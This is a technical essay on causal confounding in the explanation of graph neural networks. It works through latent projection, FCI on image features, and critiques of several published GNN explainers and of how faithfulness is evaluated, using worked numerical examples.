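A subgraph explanation shows only part of what the network used. On the path of three nodes, a user might see node 2's input, node 1's hidden value and the output, but not the other two inputs or the target's hidden value. The omitted inputs still affect both node 1's hidden value and the output, so a correct diagram has to show their influence. The standard way to do this is latent projection, which takes a causal graph and a list of variables to leave out, and returns a smaller graph of the remaining variables.

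### Latent projection step by step

The smaller graph can contain ordinary arrows and two-headed arrows, called bidirected edges, which stand for hidden common causes. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives rules for leaving out a single variable $u$. One erases $u$ with all its edges, and then adds an edge between two remaining variables $w_1$ and $w_2$ in these cases:

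| Edges before | Edge to add |
|---|---|
| $w_1 \leftarrow u \rightarrow w_2$ | $w_1 \leftrightarrow w_2$ |
| $w_1 \leftrightarrow u \rightarrow w_2$ | $w_1 \leftrightarrow w_2$ |
| $w_1 \rightarrow u \rightarrow w_2$ | $w_1 \rightarrow w_2$ |

If $u$ is a collider between the two variables, one adds nothing, because ignoring a common effect doesn't make its causes dependent.

In the barometer example, pressure has two children, so leaving it out gives $\text{reading} \leftrightarrow \text{storm}$. The two-headed arrow is needed because substituting pressure's equation into the other two puts the background term $U_L$ in both, so the reading and the storm share a source of randomness. Simply erasing pressure and its arrows would leave two unconnected variables, which would wrongly imply that storms are equally likely after low and high readings, when the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.17 respectively.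 *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) likewise warns that merely restricting a graph to some of its variables loses causal information.

The path of three nodes takes three steps. Both $x_1$ and $x_i$ affect the two hidden values, so leaving out either input gives $h_1^{(1)} \leftrightarrow h_i^{(1)}$. Leaving out $h_i^{(1)}$, which affects the output, then gives $h_1^{(1)} \leftrightarrow y$. The final graph is

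$$x_2 \rightarrow h_1^{(1)} \rightarrow y, \qquad h_1^{(1)} \leftrightarrow y$$

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Two edges now connect the hidden value and the output, one for the effect and one for the omitted common causes. The regression slope of 5/3 in the earlier log combined the two. No bidirected edge connects to $x_2$, so its total effect is unconfounded as long as the inputs vary independently. If the three papers share a topic, leaving out the topic as well adds $x_2 \leftrightarrow y$, which explains the inflated slope of 3.

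*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) defines the projection for any number of omitted variables at once. The projected graph has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if the original graph has a directed path from $i$ to $j$ whose intermediate variables, if any, are all omitted. If the original graph has only ordinary arrows, the projected graph has a bidirected edge between $i$ and $j$ when some omitted variable has such a path to each of them.

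A bidirected edge doesn't show how many common causes there are or what they are. These details are left out partly because doing so makes it easier to search for the right model. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) notes that the search can cover a finite set of graphs that allow bidirected edges, instead of a potentially infinite class of graphs with hidden variables. There are only six such graphs for two observed variables if cycles are excluded.

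### Leaving a variable out is not deleting it

Marginalisation leaves a variable out of the description while it still varies in the data, so it can hide a confounder. Deletion cannot, because it removes the variable from the input and runs the network again, which fixes the variable at "absent".

Suppose a target has neighbours A and B, whose values $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the paper is about theory and 0 otherwise. Each value is 1 half of the time, and because neighbours tend to share a topic, the two values agree in 80% of cases. The network returns

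$$y = a + b + 2ab$$

In this network, deleting B has the same result as setting $b$ to 0. A researcher who wants to know the effect of $a$ could get four different answers:

| What the researcher does | Average output at $a=1$ minus that at $a=0$ |
|---|---|
| Compares recorded runs and ignores B | 3.2 |
| Sets $a$ by coin flip and ignores B | 2 |
| Deletes B, then changes $a$ | 1 |
| Keeps $b$ at 1, then changes $a$ | 3 |

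Only the 3.2 is confounded. It is larger than the effect in any individual graph because neighbours with $a=1$ usually come with $b=1$, and $b=1$ raises the output on its own. The coin flip removes this bias even though B is still missing from the records.

The effect of $a$ is 1 in a graph without B and 3 in a graph where B is about theory. If the user's graph contains B, the 1 is the effect in the wrong graph, but adjusting for a confounder would not change it to 3. Explainers that run the network on a subgraph, as Liu and colleagues' does, have this problem because they leave out the rest of the graph.

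### Features that people can name

An omitted common cause is especially likely when people describe an input in their own terms. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning* that the pixels of an image are not confounded with a prediction, because the prediction is a fixed function of them. But a pixel is rarely a useful explanation, and people would rather know whether a bird's curved beak mattered.

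Someone records "curved beak" after looking at the photograph, and the network doesn't receive this label as an input. Suppose that species with curved beaks also tend to have red wings, and that the network uses only the wings. The beak will then be associated with the prediction, even though redrawing the beak wouldn't change the prediction. If the records include the beak but not the species or the wings, latent projection gives $\text{beak} \leftrightarrow \text{prediction}$.

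Sani and colleagues want to find such edges from data. They follow the philosopher James Woodward in saying that a factor helps explain an outcome if some intervention on the factor would change the outcome's distribution. They apply this criterion to predictions in general, so a user can't learn from their method why a particular photograph got its label.

Sani and colleagues' method needs a table with the recorded features $Z$ and the prediction $\hat Y$ for each image. An algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge if the two variables are independent, either across all images or among images with the same values of some other variables. It then uses the pattern of independences to determine some of the arrowheads. Sani and colleagues add the assumption that the prediction does not cause any of the features.

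The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal structures that fit the independences. Three kinds of edge can connect a feature to the prediction:

| Edge | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $Z \rightarrow \hat Y$ | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ | The feature is not a cause, and hidden common causes account for the association |
| $Z \circ\!\!\rightarrow \hat Y$ | The feature may or may not be a cause |

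These graphs have at most one edge between two variables, while a latent projection can have two. An arrow therefore means that the feature has some effect, but a hidden common cause may still distort the size of the association.

### A simulation with four shapes

Sani and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 artificial images containing horizontal bars ($H$), vertical bars ($V$), circles ($C$) and rectangles ($R$), along with random noise. An imaginary research subject responds to some images ($Y=1$) and not to others. With $U_1$ and $U_2$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the probabilities are

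$$P(H=1) = U_1, \qquad P(V=1) = 1 - U_1, \qquad P(C=1) = U_2$$

$$P(R=1) = \sigma(0.75H + 0.5C)$$

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma(-0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C)$$

So only vertical bars and circles affect the response. The researchers trained an image network on the pixels, and it predicted the response correctly for 81% of 2,000 new images. The equations imply that the best possible rule, which is to predict a response whenever the image has a vertical bar or a circle, is right 81.4% of the time. The numbers below assume that the network follows this rule.

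They then left the circle off the list of features, as an expert might by mistake, and gave FCI only $H$, $V$, $R$ and $\hat Y$. FCI returned $R \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ and marked the vertical bar as a possible cause. Both results are right, and the bidirected edge suggests that something is missing from the list.

One can follow the steps from the equations. Horizontal and vertical bars both depend on $U_1$, so an image with one is less likely to have the other. As a result, the network predicts a response for 67% of images with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without. (Sani and colleagues' description says that the horizontal bar is independent of the response, which contradicts their equations.) Among images with the same value of $V$, however, the difference disappears, so FCI removes the edge between $H$ and $\hat Y$. It also removes the edge between $V$ and $R$, which are independent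 among images with the same value of $H$. Four edges remain:

$$V - H, \qquad H - R, \qquad R - \hat Y, \qquad V - \hat Y$$

The rectangle is now between the horizontal bar and the prediction. If it were a mediator or a common cause, the path through it would be open, and FCI would have had to hold it fixed to make the other two independent. Holding $V$ fixed was enough, so the rectangle must be a collider, with arrowheads pointing into it from both sides. By the same reasoning, the prediction is a collider between the vertical bar and the rectangle. The edge between the rectangle and the prediction therefore has an arrowhead at each end. The edge between the vertical bar and the prediction keeps its circle at the vertical bar, because nothing determines the mark at that end.

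### When two paths cancel

FCI works only if variables that are independent in the data have no open path between them. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, which is different from the faithfulness score of an explanation. The assumption fails when two open paths between the same variables have effects that cancel.

The simulation comes close to this. Circles make both rectangles and a predicted response more likely, which creates a positive association between the two. But horizontal bars also make rectangles more likely, and they tend to come without vertical bars, which creates a negative association. Together the two paths leave a small difference, with the network predicting a response for 76.0% of images with a rectangle and 73.2% of those without. With 5,000 images, a test at the usual 5% level would detect this difference only a little more than half the time. When the test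 misses it, FCI removes the edge that would have indicated the missing circle variable.

The dependence is much clearer among images without a vertical bar, where the figures are 54% and 42%. FCI still removes the edge, because a single test that finds independence is enough.

Effects can also cancel because the training objective rewards it. Suppose a lender penalises a credit model for any correlation between its scores and gender. If income differs by gender, a model that uses income can avoid the penalty by also using gender directly to offset the resulting difference in scores. Gender then affects every score without being associated with the scores, so FCI would wrongly indicate that the model does not use gender.

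### Redrawing the image

A researcher who controls how the images are made can avoid these tests by drawing a shape and running the network. The causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average output when someone sets a concept to "present" minus the average when someone sets it to "absent". Under the rule for vertical bars and circles, the simulation gives:

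| Shape | Difference in recorded images | Effect of drawing the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Circle | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rectangle | 0.03 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | −0.17 | 0 |

Redrawing would also test the trained network more strictly, since the network might not follow the rule exactly. For instance, it could treat a rectangle's vertical side as a bar.

Photographs are harder to edit than black-and-white shapes. Someone who wants to add a sign of disease to an X-ray needs a program that changes only that sign and whatever follows from it. If the program was trained on images in which the sign usually appeared with a certain scanner's markings, it might add those too, and the measured effect of the sign would include the effect of the markings. Sani and colleagues also mentioned realistic editing as a way to check their results and hoped that generative models would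 soon make it feasible.

Even crude edits can be informative. Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand, and "electronic device" to a similar picture with a light-skinned hand. When someone coloured the dark hand beige, the label "gun" changed to "monocular". The two original pictures could have differed in many ways, but the edited picture differed from its original only in what the editor changed.

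### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues applied FCI to two sets of real images. One set came from a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The researchers grouped the species into nine classes, balanced the classes to leave 3,538 images, and merged the attributes into 26. Their network classified 86.57% of the test images correctly.

The researchers ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the same images, and recorded how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. They call this frequency edge stability. Size, eye colour and bill shape were among the most stable attributes, which is plausible for birds. To save computing time, they never held more than four attributes fixed at once, so an edge would wrongly remain if the association disappeared only when five were held fixed.

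The X-ray study was much smaller, with 120 images that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and 119 controls. The features were seven findings extracted from the written reports, such as effusion (fluid around the lungs). The network reached 74.55% accuracy on a test set of 50 images, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In 100 bootstrap samples, the stable possible causes were effusion, infiltration and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

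Seven yes-or-no features have 128 possible combinations, so there are fewer than two images per combination on average. Tests that hold several findings fixed therefore have little chance of detecting a dependence, and FCI may remove edges that should stay.

The choice of controls is a more serious problem. Sani and colleagues took them from images whose reports had "no findings", so none of the controls had any of the seven findings, and an effusion occurs only in images marked as pneumonia. A network that recognised pneumonia by some other sign and ignored effusions would still give positive predictions mostly to images with effusions. An edge marked $\circ\!\!\rightarrow$ allows for this possibility, but a plain arrow doesn't, and the estimated graphs contained both. Partial ancestral graphs can represent selection bias with extra kinds of edge, which Sani and colleagues set aside as irrelevant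 to their purposes. The bootstrap can't detect the problem, since every sample is drawn from the same controls.

### Assuming that nothing is missing

Instead of searching for hidden common causes, researchers can assume there are none. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate the effect of each input from a table of inputs and predictions, using six statistical methods that reweight the cases to balance the other inputs. The assumption is safe for a network's raw inputs because the table contains every input the network receives.

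It is less safe in their experiment with handwritten digits. They compressed each image's 784 pixels into ten numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and estimated the effect of each number on the predicted digit. But the classifier had read the original pixels, so any detail lost in compression could have influenced the prediction while being correlated with the ten numbers. To check the results, they set the supposedly causal numbers to zero and found that the reconstructed images no longer looked like the same digits, which shows that the numbers affect the reconstruction. Running the classifier on the altered images would have shown whether the numbers also affected the prediction.

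Even a table that leaves no variables out can be a poor substitute for running the model. In a study of Parkinson's disease, Khademi and Honavar's estimates for one measure of voice jitter ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, and both extremes were statistically significant. Another input is, by definition, three times that measure, so the records can't separate the effects of the two.

### Node features as a confounder

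Many GNN explainers show edges but leave out the node features. Lin, Lan and colleagues argue in *OrphicX* that these features confound the relation between a graph's structure and its prediction. They assume that hidden factors, some causal ($Z_c$) and some spurious ($Z_s$), generate the edges $A$, and that the edges and the node features $X$ then determine the prediction $y$. Their explainer learns the factors with an autoencoder and converts the causal ones into a subgraph. They measure the causal factors' influence by back-door adjustment, averaging over the node features. In practice, they draw these features from the whole data set (five draws in the experiments), so one molecule's structure may be combined with another's atoms.

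For example, suppose a GNN returns 0.9 for a molecule that has both a ring and a nitrogen atom, and 0.1 for every other molecule. Half of all molecules contain nitrogen, but 80% of those with a ring do. In the raw data, the average output is 0.74 with a ring and 0.1 without, a difference of 0.64. Adjusting for nitrogen reduces the difference to 0.4, which is the correct average effect of a ring. However, breaking the ring lowers the output by 0.8 in a molecule with nitrogen and changes nothing in one without. The average is therefore of little use to someone asking about a single molecule.

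The adjustment makes sense when the question is about structure in general, but it then relies on the graph's assumption that the node features account for every common cause of the causal factors and the prediction. If something else, such as a molecule's chemical family, affected both $Z_c$ and $Z_s$, adjusting for the atoms would not be enough. The estimate would also include the influence of the spurious factors as an effect of the causal ones, because Lin and colleagues sample $Z_s$ from its distribution given $Z_c$ and $X$.

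Their main results don't test this assumption. On Mutag, a set of 4,337 molecules, they measured sufficiency: OrphicX's subgraphs reproduced the GNN's label in 71.4% of cases when they contained half of the edges, compared with 65.0% for GNNExplainer. In another experiment, they intervened on the learned factors by adding random noise. The strongest noise reduced the GNN's accuracy from 0.935 to 0.826 when added to the causal factors, but only to 0.926 when added to the spurious ones. The factors labelled causal therefore had more effect on the GNN's predictions, at least in that experiment. Neither result shows whether the node features were a confounder or whether adjusting for them helped.

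### A claim to reduce unobserved confounding

In *CIDER*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim for their explainer, which is meant to find the part of a graph that causes the real label, such as a disease, and not just the part that determines a GNN's output. They also say it reduces the influence of unmeasured confounders.

CIDER divides the edges into a causal subgraph $E^c$ and a spurious subgraph $E^s$. It replaces the spurious edges with new ones sampled to be compatible with the causal subgraph. It trains until this replacement no longer changes the GNN's output or, in the version for real labels, the GNN's ability to predict those labels. It repeats the division several times, each time removing more of the edges it classifies as spurious.

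In their argument about confounders, Zhang and colleagues consider a hidden factor $E^u$ that affects both the label and some of the spurious edges $E^s$. They call the affected edges $E^{su}$. They assume that the causal subgraph $E^c$ contributes more to the label than $E^u$ does, and that other unmeasured influences on $E^{su}$ are stronger still. From this they conclude that $E^c$ together with $E^{su}$ predicts the label less well than $E^c$ together with all of $E^s$, so CIDER will remove $E^{su}$.

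The conclusion doesn't follow. Since $E^{su}$ is part of $E^s$, the comparison shows only that the other spurious edges carry some information about the label. To justify removing $E^{su}$, one would have to show that it adds nothing to the prediction once $E^c$ is known, but a variable that shares a hidden cause with the label normally does add something.

The barometer is a simple counterexample. Suppose the reading is the only measured variable and the storm is the label. If CIDER treated the reading as spurious and replaced it with a random one, the predicted probability of a storm after a low reading would change from 0.73 to 0.45. That change would violate CIDER's own criterion, so CIDER would have to keep the reading as causal. The pressure is the kind of unmeasured confounder that the method is supposed to handle.

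Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this ability needs further experiments. Their existing experiments measure how well the selected edges predict. On blood samples from 124 people who were healthy or had COVID-19 or influenza, CIDER reduced a network of 498 links between genes to 30, and the GNN's accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. This is useful for developing a compact test for the disease, but it doesn't show that the genes cause the disease. The reverse is more plausible here, because an infection changes which genes are active in the blood. Most of the genes they identified are related to immunity, as one would expect of a response to infection.

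### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Some explanations mark what they omit. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which use a network of interpretable features connected by arrows to show how a language model produced a particular output. The features don't reproduce the model's calculation exactly, so the graphs include error nodes for the difference. An error node has arrows to later parts of the graph but none coming in, as if it were an independent input.

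But the error usually depends on the same text as everything else. Suppose a feature $f$ adds its value to a score $y$, and that the part of the calculation the features miss is $e = 0.5f$, so that

$$y = f + e$$

If $f$ is 4, the graph correctly attributes 4 of the total score of 6 to the feature and 2 to the error node. Setting the feature to zero in the actual model would reduce the score to 0, because the error also depends on the feature, but a reader of the graph might expect a score of 2. The graph omits a path through a mediator, and no common cause is involved.

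Confounding appears if the error instead depends on an earlier feature that also affects $f$. Latent projection would then include $f \leftrightarrow e$, but the attribution graph shows no connection between them. Across many prompts, the score would rise with $f$ by more than $f$'s direct effect, and nothing in the graph would explain why. Setting $f$ by hand in the original model would give the correct effect, even if the source of the error were unknown.

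## Is distribution shift a confounder when a subgraph is tested?

Setting part of an input by hand prevents confounding, but it can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. This routinely happens when researchers test a subgraph explanation. In the usual test, removal-based evaluation, they feed only the subgraph to the network and use the network's probability for the original class to measure the subgraph's importance.

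The test can give a correct explanation a low score. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues used 3,000 artificial graphs, each a random tree with a house, a cycle or a crane attached, and trained a GNN to name the shape. The network classified one of these graphs as "House", but when given only the house, it assigned that class a probability of 0.21. Another subgraph, with less of the relevant information, scored 0.70. Across the data set, the shape alone scored 0.438 on average, compared with 0.958 for the full graph.

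The network had probably never received a house without a tree during training, so it hadn't learned to classify one. It classified many different subgraphs as cycles. Such a difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift. It also occurs with molecules, because removing atoms or bonds can leave a chemically invalid structure.

### Completing the subgraph

Wu and colleagues treat the shift as a confounder. In their causal diagram, $G$ is the full graph, $G_s$ the subgraph, $Y$ the prediction and $D$ the distribution shift:

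$$G \rightarrow G_s \rightarrow Y, \qquad G_s \leftarrow D \rightarrow Y$$

The second path is a back-door path. Nobody can measure $D$, so Wu and colleagues use front-door adjustment, which needs a mediator. Their mediator is a surrogate, $G_s^*$, which is a realistic full graph built around the subgraph. They call the method Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE).

A generator produces the surrogates by turning each node into a random vector and each pair of vectors into the probability of a link. It is trained to restore missing links, give graphs of the same class similar vectors, and produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DSE then runs the GNN on a sample of these completed graphs. In one example, a subgraph of a negative film review contained the word "weak" and the link from "n't" to "funny". It scored 0.385 alone and 0.913 with 50 completions.

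The experiments used the tree graphs, handwritten digits converted into graphs of 75 image regions, and film review sentences converted into graphs of words. Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by each test and compared the rankings with a reference. For the trees and digits, the reference was the share of each explanation that belonged to the true shape or digit. For the reviews, 70 volunteers chose the best explanations. The rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.011 to 0.943 on trees, from −0.142 to 0.943 on digits, and from 0.657 to 0.714 on reviews.

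These results are less decisive than they look. The correlation of 0.943 on digits depends on tiny differences between scores close to chance. The explainers' DSE scores ranged only from 10.8% to 12.3%, although their precision ranged from 2% to 58%, and a network guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%. Agreement with the reference was much weaker for individual explanations. For GNNExplainer on digits, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.17.

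The completed graphs were not very realistic either. Completing the true shapes in the tree data raised their average score from 0.438 to 0.603, still far below 0.958. Adding links at random gave 0.451. One reason, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the generator can add links only between nodes already in the subgraph. A house has five nodes and six links, so the generator could add at most four links, all inside the house, and could not restore the tree.

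### Whether the shift is a separate cause

A confounder has to vary separately from the supposed cause. But a trained network normally returns the same output whenever it receives the same subgraph, and how unusual that subgraph is depends only on the subgraph and the training data. With the network and training data fixed, no other variable could make the house subgraph score 0.21 on one occasion and 0.9 on another.

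In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that $D$ combines the training data, the network's weights and the explainer. These affect both the choice of subgraph and the prediction, so they can confound a comparison *between* networks. Suppose one network gives every subgraph a score of 0.9 and its explainer always selects the house, while another gives every subgraph 0.3 and its explainer always selects part of the tree. In the pooled results, houses score 0.9 and trees 0.3, although swapping the subgraphs would not change either network's score. A user who asks about one network has already fixed the weights, which removes this confounder.

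The diagnosis makes more sense if the supposed cause is a feature of the subgraph, such as containing a complete house. Explainers usually have a size limit, so a subgraph that includes the whole house has less room for the tree. Suppose a network gives these probabilities of "House":

| | Without a tree | With part of a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete house | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No complete house | 0.1 | 0.5 |

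A complete house raises the score in both columns. But if 80% of the subgraphs with a complete house lack a tree, and 80% of the others have part of one, the average score is 0.34 with a complete house and 0.42 without. The missing tree confounds the comparison because the explainer tends to leave out the tree when it includes the complete house. For artificial graphs, a researcher can solve this without a generator by keeping the tree, replacing the house with a cycle, and running the network on both the original and the altered graph.

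The house's score of 0.21 still correctly measures what the network does with a bare house, but it is a poor measure of the house's role in the original prediction, where the tree was present.

### What the front-door formula computes

If $g$ is the subgraph under test, $g^*$ a completed graph and $g'$ any subgraph that might have been selected, DSE estimates

$$P(Y \mid do(g)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid g^*, g')\, P(g')$$

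The network receives only the completed graph. Its prediction is therefore $f(g^*)$, whichever subgraph that graph was built around, and the inner sum is $f(g^*)$ times the sum of all the $P(g')$, which is 1. That leaves

$$P(Y \mid do(g)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g)\, f(g^*)$$

This score is the average prediction over completions. If a subgraph has two possible completions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the network returns 0.9 and 0.4 for them, the score is $0.7 \cdot 0.9 + 0.3 \cdot 0.4 = 0.75$. Adjusting for $g'$ has no effect.

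Wu and colleagues argue the opposite. FIDO, an earlier method for images, averages predictions over plausible replacements for the missing region. They say its estimate is biased because it lacks DSE's adjustment, which would give different weights to the subgraphs that could have led to the same completed graph. But the prediction is the same for all of those subgraphs, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same average.

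In practice, the adjustment could introduce an error. A completed graph must contain the subgraph it was built around, so many pairs of $g^*$ and $g'$ never occur. If only 5% of possible subgraphs fit into a completed graph and the sum includes only those, a prediction of 0.9 falls to 0.045 for reasons unrelated to how the network works.

The generator also breaks a condition of the front-door criterion, which doesn't allow an open back-door path between the supposed cause and the mediator. Wu and colleagues describe an encoder that reads the full graph as well as the subgraph, so the full graph affects both the subgraph and its completion. A poor subgraph could get a high score because the generator restored evidence from the full graph.

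### When completions bring companions

Even a perfect generator would give each subgraph its usual companions. On the earlier path of three nodes, the output is $2x_1 + 2x_i + x_2$, and each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that the inputs average zero, that they follow a normal distribution, and that the explanation shows only $x_2$. In realistic completions, each of the other two inputs averages $0.5x_2$, so the average output is

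$$2(0.5x_2) + 2(0.5x_2) + x_2 = 3x_2$$

The score rises by 3 for each unit of $x_2$, which is the confounded slope from the researcher's log rather than the true effect of 1. DSE fills in links rather than node values, but links can also be correlated. Averaging over realistic completions is a form of conditional attribution, so it describes what the network tends to output for natural graphs that contain the subgraph.

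Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also worked on DSE, made a similar criticism in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*. Their example is a set of molecules in which chloride usually appears with an amino group, and the amino group causes mutations. A generator that learns this pattern will usually add an amino group to a subgraph containing chloride. If it does so 90% of the time, and the GNN returns 0.9 with an amino group and 0.1 without, chloride gets a score of 0.82 even if the GNN ignores chloride.

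DSE's generator couldn't add an amino group whose atoms were missing from the subgraph. A generator that could add atoms would produce more realistic molecules but be more prone to this bias.

Fang and colleagues also tested DSE again, with a partly different set of explainers. Their alternative, OAR, keeps the explanation fixed and randomly adds and deletes links in the rest of the graph. It gives less weight to graphs that look unusual and measures how close the average prediction stays to the original. A simpler version, SimOAR, omits the weights and makes only a few changes at a time. The next table shows the reported agreement with a reference ranking of six explainers. The values correspond to the share of pairs of explainers in the right order, so guessing would give about 0.5.

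| Data | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (artificial shapes) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (trees with shapes) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Digits | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Molecules | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

DSE did no better than plain removal overall, and on digits it did worse than guessing. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and compared only six explainers, but they did not find the large advantage that Wu and colleagues reported.

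### Deleting only a few links

Another way to reduce the shift is to change less of the graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) starts from two common scores. Fid+ measures how much deleting the explanation lowers the predicted probability, and a high value suggests that the explanation is necessary. Fid− measures how much deleting everything else lowers it, and a low value suggests that the explanation is sufficient.

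Their robust versions delete a random selection of links many times and average the results. The robust Fid+ deletes each link in the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and the robust Fid− keeps each link outside it with probability $\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ deletes no links, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the network always received most of the graph.

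The scores were tested by removing up to 90% of the links in the correct explanation and adding up to 90% of the links outside it. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage increases. For one common type of GNN, the rank correlation between Fid+ and the amount of damage, ideally −1, ranged from −0.92 to 0.23 on four data sets. For the robust version of Fid+, the correlation was between −0.99 and −1 on all four.

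With a second type of GNN, both versions of Fid+ gave worse explanations better scores on Tree-Grid, a data set of trees with attached grids (the correlation was +1). Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalised poorly on the task. If so, it may not have relied on the grid, which would make the supposedly correct explanation wrong for that network. This is a problem for most of these comparisons, including those of Wu and Fang and their colleagues, because they treat a planted shape as the right answer.

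Small deletions also miss redundant evidence. In the earlier example of a network that takes the maximum, neighbours A and B are each enough for the network to predict "Theory", and deleting both lowers that label's probability by 0.68. If each is deleted with probability 0.1, both are deleted only 1% of the time, and the label's probability falls by 0.008 on average. Robust Fid+ would therefore rate A and B as almost unnecessary.

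Sufficiency scores can also mislead in this example. If the explanation contains only C, the neighbour with the lowest value, randomly deleting 10% of the other links again lowers the probability by 0.008 on average. This small drop makes C look nearly sufficient, but the network returns 0.27 when C is the only neighbour. SimOAR has the same weakness because it also makes a few random changes outside the explanation.

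A score based on small deletions measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes near the original graph, while plain removal measures how the prediction changes far from it. Small deletions suit a user who worries about a few missing links, but only larger deletions can show that A and B can substitute for each other.

### Scores that disagree

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores like these follow one template. Each score is defined by which changes are made to the graph and how the change in the output is measured. The same explanation can score very well under one set of choices and very badly under another.

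They demonstrated this with LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that produce their own explanations. The next table shows how sufficient the explanations were, on a scale from 0 to 100, under four ways of changing the rest of the graph. The first two columns use graphs like those in training, and the last two use graphs from a shifted distribution.

| | Replace or delete, familiar | Delete only, familiar | Replace or delete, shifted | Delete only, shifted |
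|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

CIGA came last in both tests on familiar graphs and first in one of the tests on shifted graphs. Some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the exact order isn't certain. Even so, readers can learn little from an average score unless they know which changes produced it. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could make its explanations of loan decisions look more faithful than they are by choosing a favourable test and withholding the details.

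They also found that Fid+ and its robust version don't penalise irrelevant links in an explanation. Suppose the target uses information from only one neighbour, and one explanation contains just the link to that neighbour while another adds a long chain of irrelevant links. Deleting either explanation removes the link to that neighbour, so both get the same Fid+. In an experiment with GSAT, robust Fid+ was 18 when the explanation contained the top 30% of links and 21 when it contained the top 90%.

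Their solution is to delete a fixed number of links from the explanation, so that a deletion is less likely to remove a relevant link if the explanation also contains irrelevant ones. With this score, GSAT's necessity fell from 54 for the smaller explanation to 34 for the larger one. The number has to be the same for every graph in the data set. Suppose it were instead 10% of each graph's links, and an explanation had two links, only one of them relevant. In a graph of 10 links, the test would delete one link from the explanation and remove the relevant one half the time. In a graph of 20, it would delete both and always remove the relevant one.

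Azzolin and colleagues call this confounding because the full graph affects both the explanation and the number of deletions. Graph size varies between the cases being compared, unlike the shift in Wu and colleagues' diagram. It can distort a ranking of explanations from different graphs, but not the result of any single deletion.

They also question whether perfect faithfulness is worth pursuing. Their strict definition requires that changes outside the explanation never affect the output and that changes inside it always do. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they never give two different neighbourhoods the same internal value. For such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is the whole neighbourhood that the network's layers can reach. That neighbourhood is the same whatever the weights are, so the explanation contains no information about what the network learned.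 A useful explanation has to leave out parts that have some effect, and researchers disagree about how to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

### Retraining the network or restricting the counterfactual

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on incomplete inputs before measuring faithfulness, instead of changing the test. The test inputs are then closer to the model's training data, but the fine-tuned model has different weights from the one that made the prediction. If it has learned to use other evidence, the score measures faithfulness to the wrong model. Zheng and colleagues rejected retraining because the evaluator often has access only to the network's outputs.

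Other methods try to generate explanations that already resemble real graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists several, including ProxyExplainer, which builds realistic substitutes for the subgraph, and D4Explainer, which generates realistic counterfactuals.

A recent example is ICExplainer, from *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). It adds random noise to a graph's links and trains a model to remove the noise. The training objective favours graphs that resemble the original but that the GNN labels differently. The resulting graph can have links added as well as removed.

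On a set of real molecules, ICExplainer changed the GNN's label in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for CF², the best competitor on that measure. It altered about 5% of each graph, while CF² altered 46%. To check whether the counterfactual graphs were realistic, Chen and colleagues compared them with the originals on three structural statistics, including how many links each node has. ICExplainer's total discrepancy for molecules was 0.163, only slightly lower than ProxyExplainer's 0.168 but well below D4Explainer's 0.231. Its advantage over the best competitor was larger on the three artificial data sets.

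A collection of graphs with a low discrepancy can still include impossible molecules, because none of the three statistics measures whether each atom has a permitted number of bonds, and the comparison covers whole collections. Part of the improvement may also come simply from making fewer changes.

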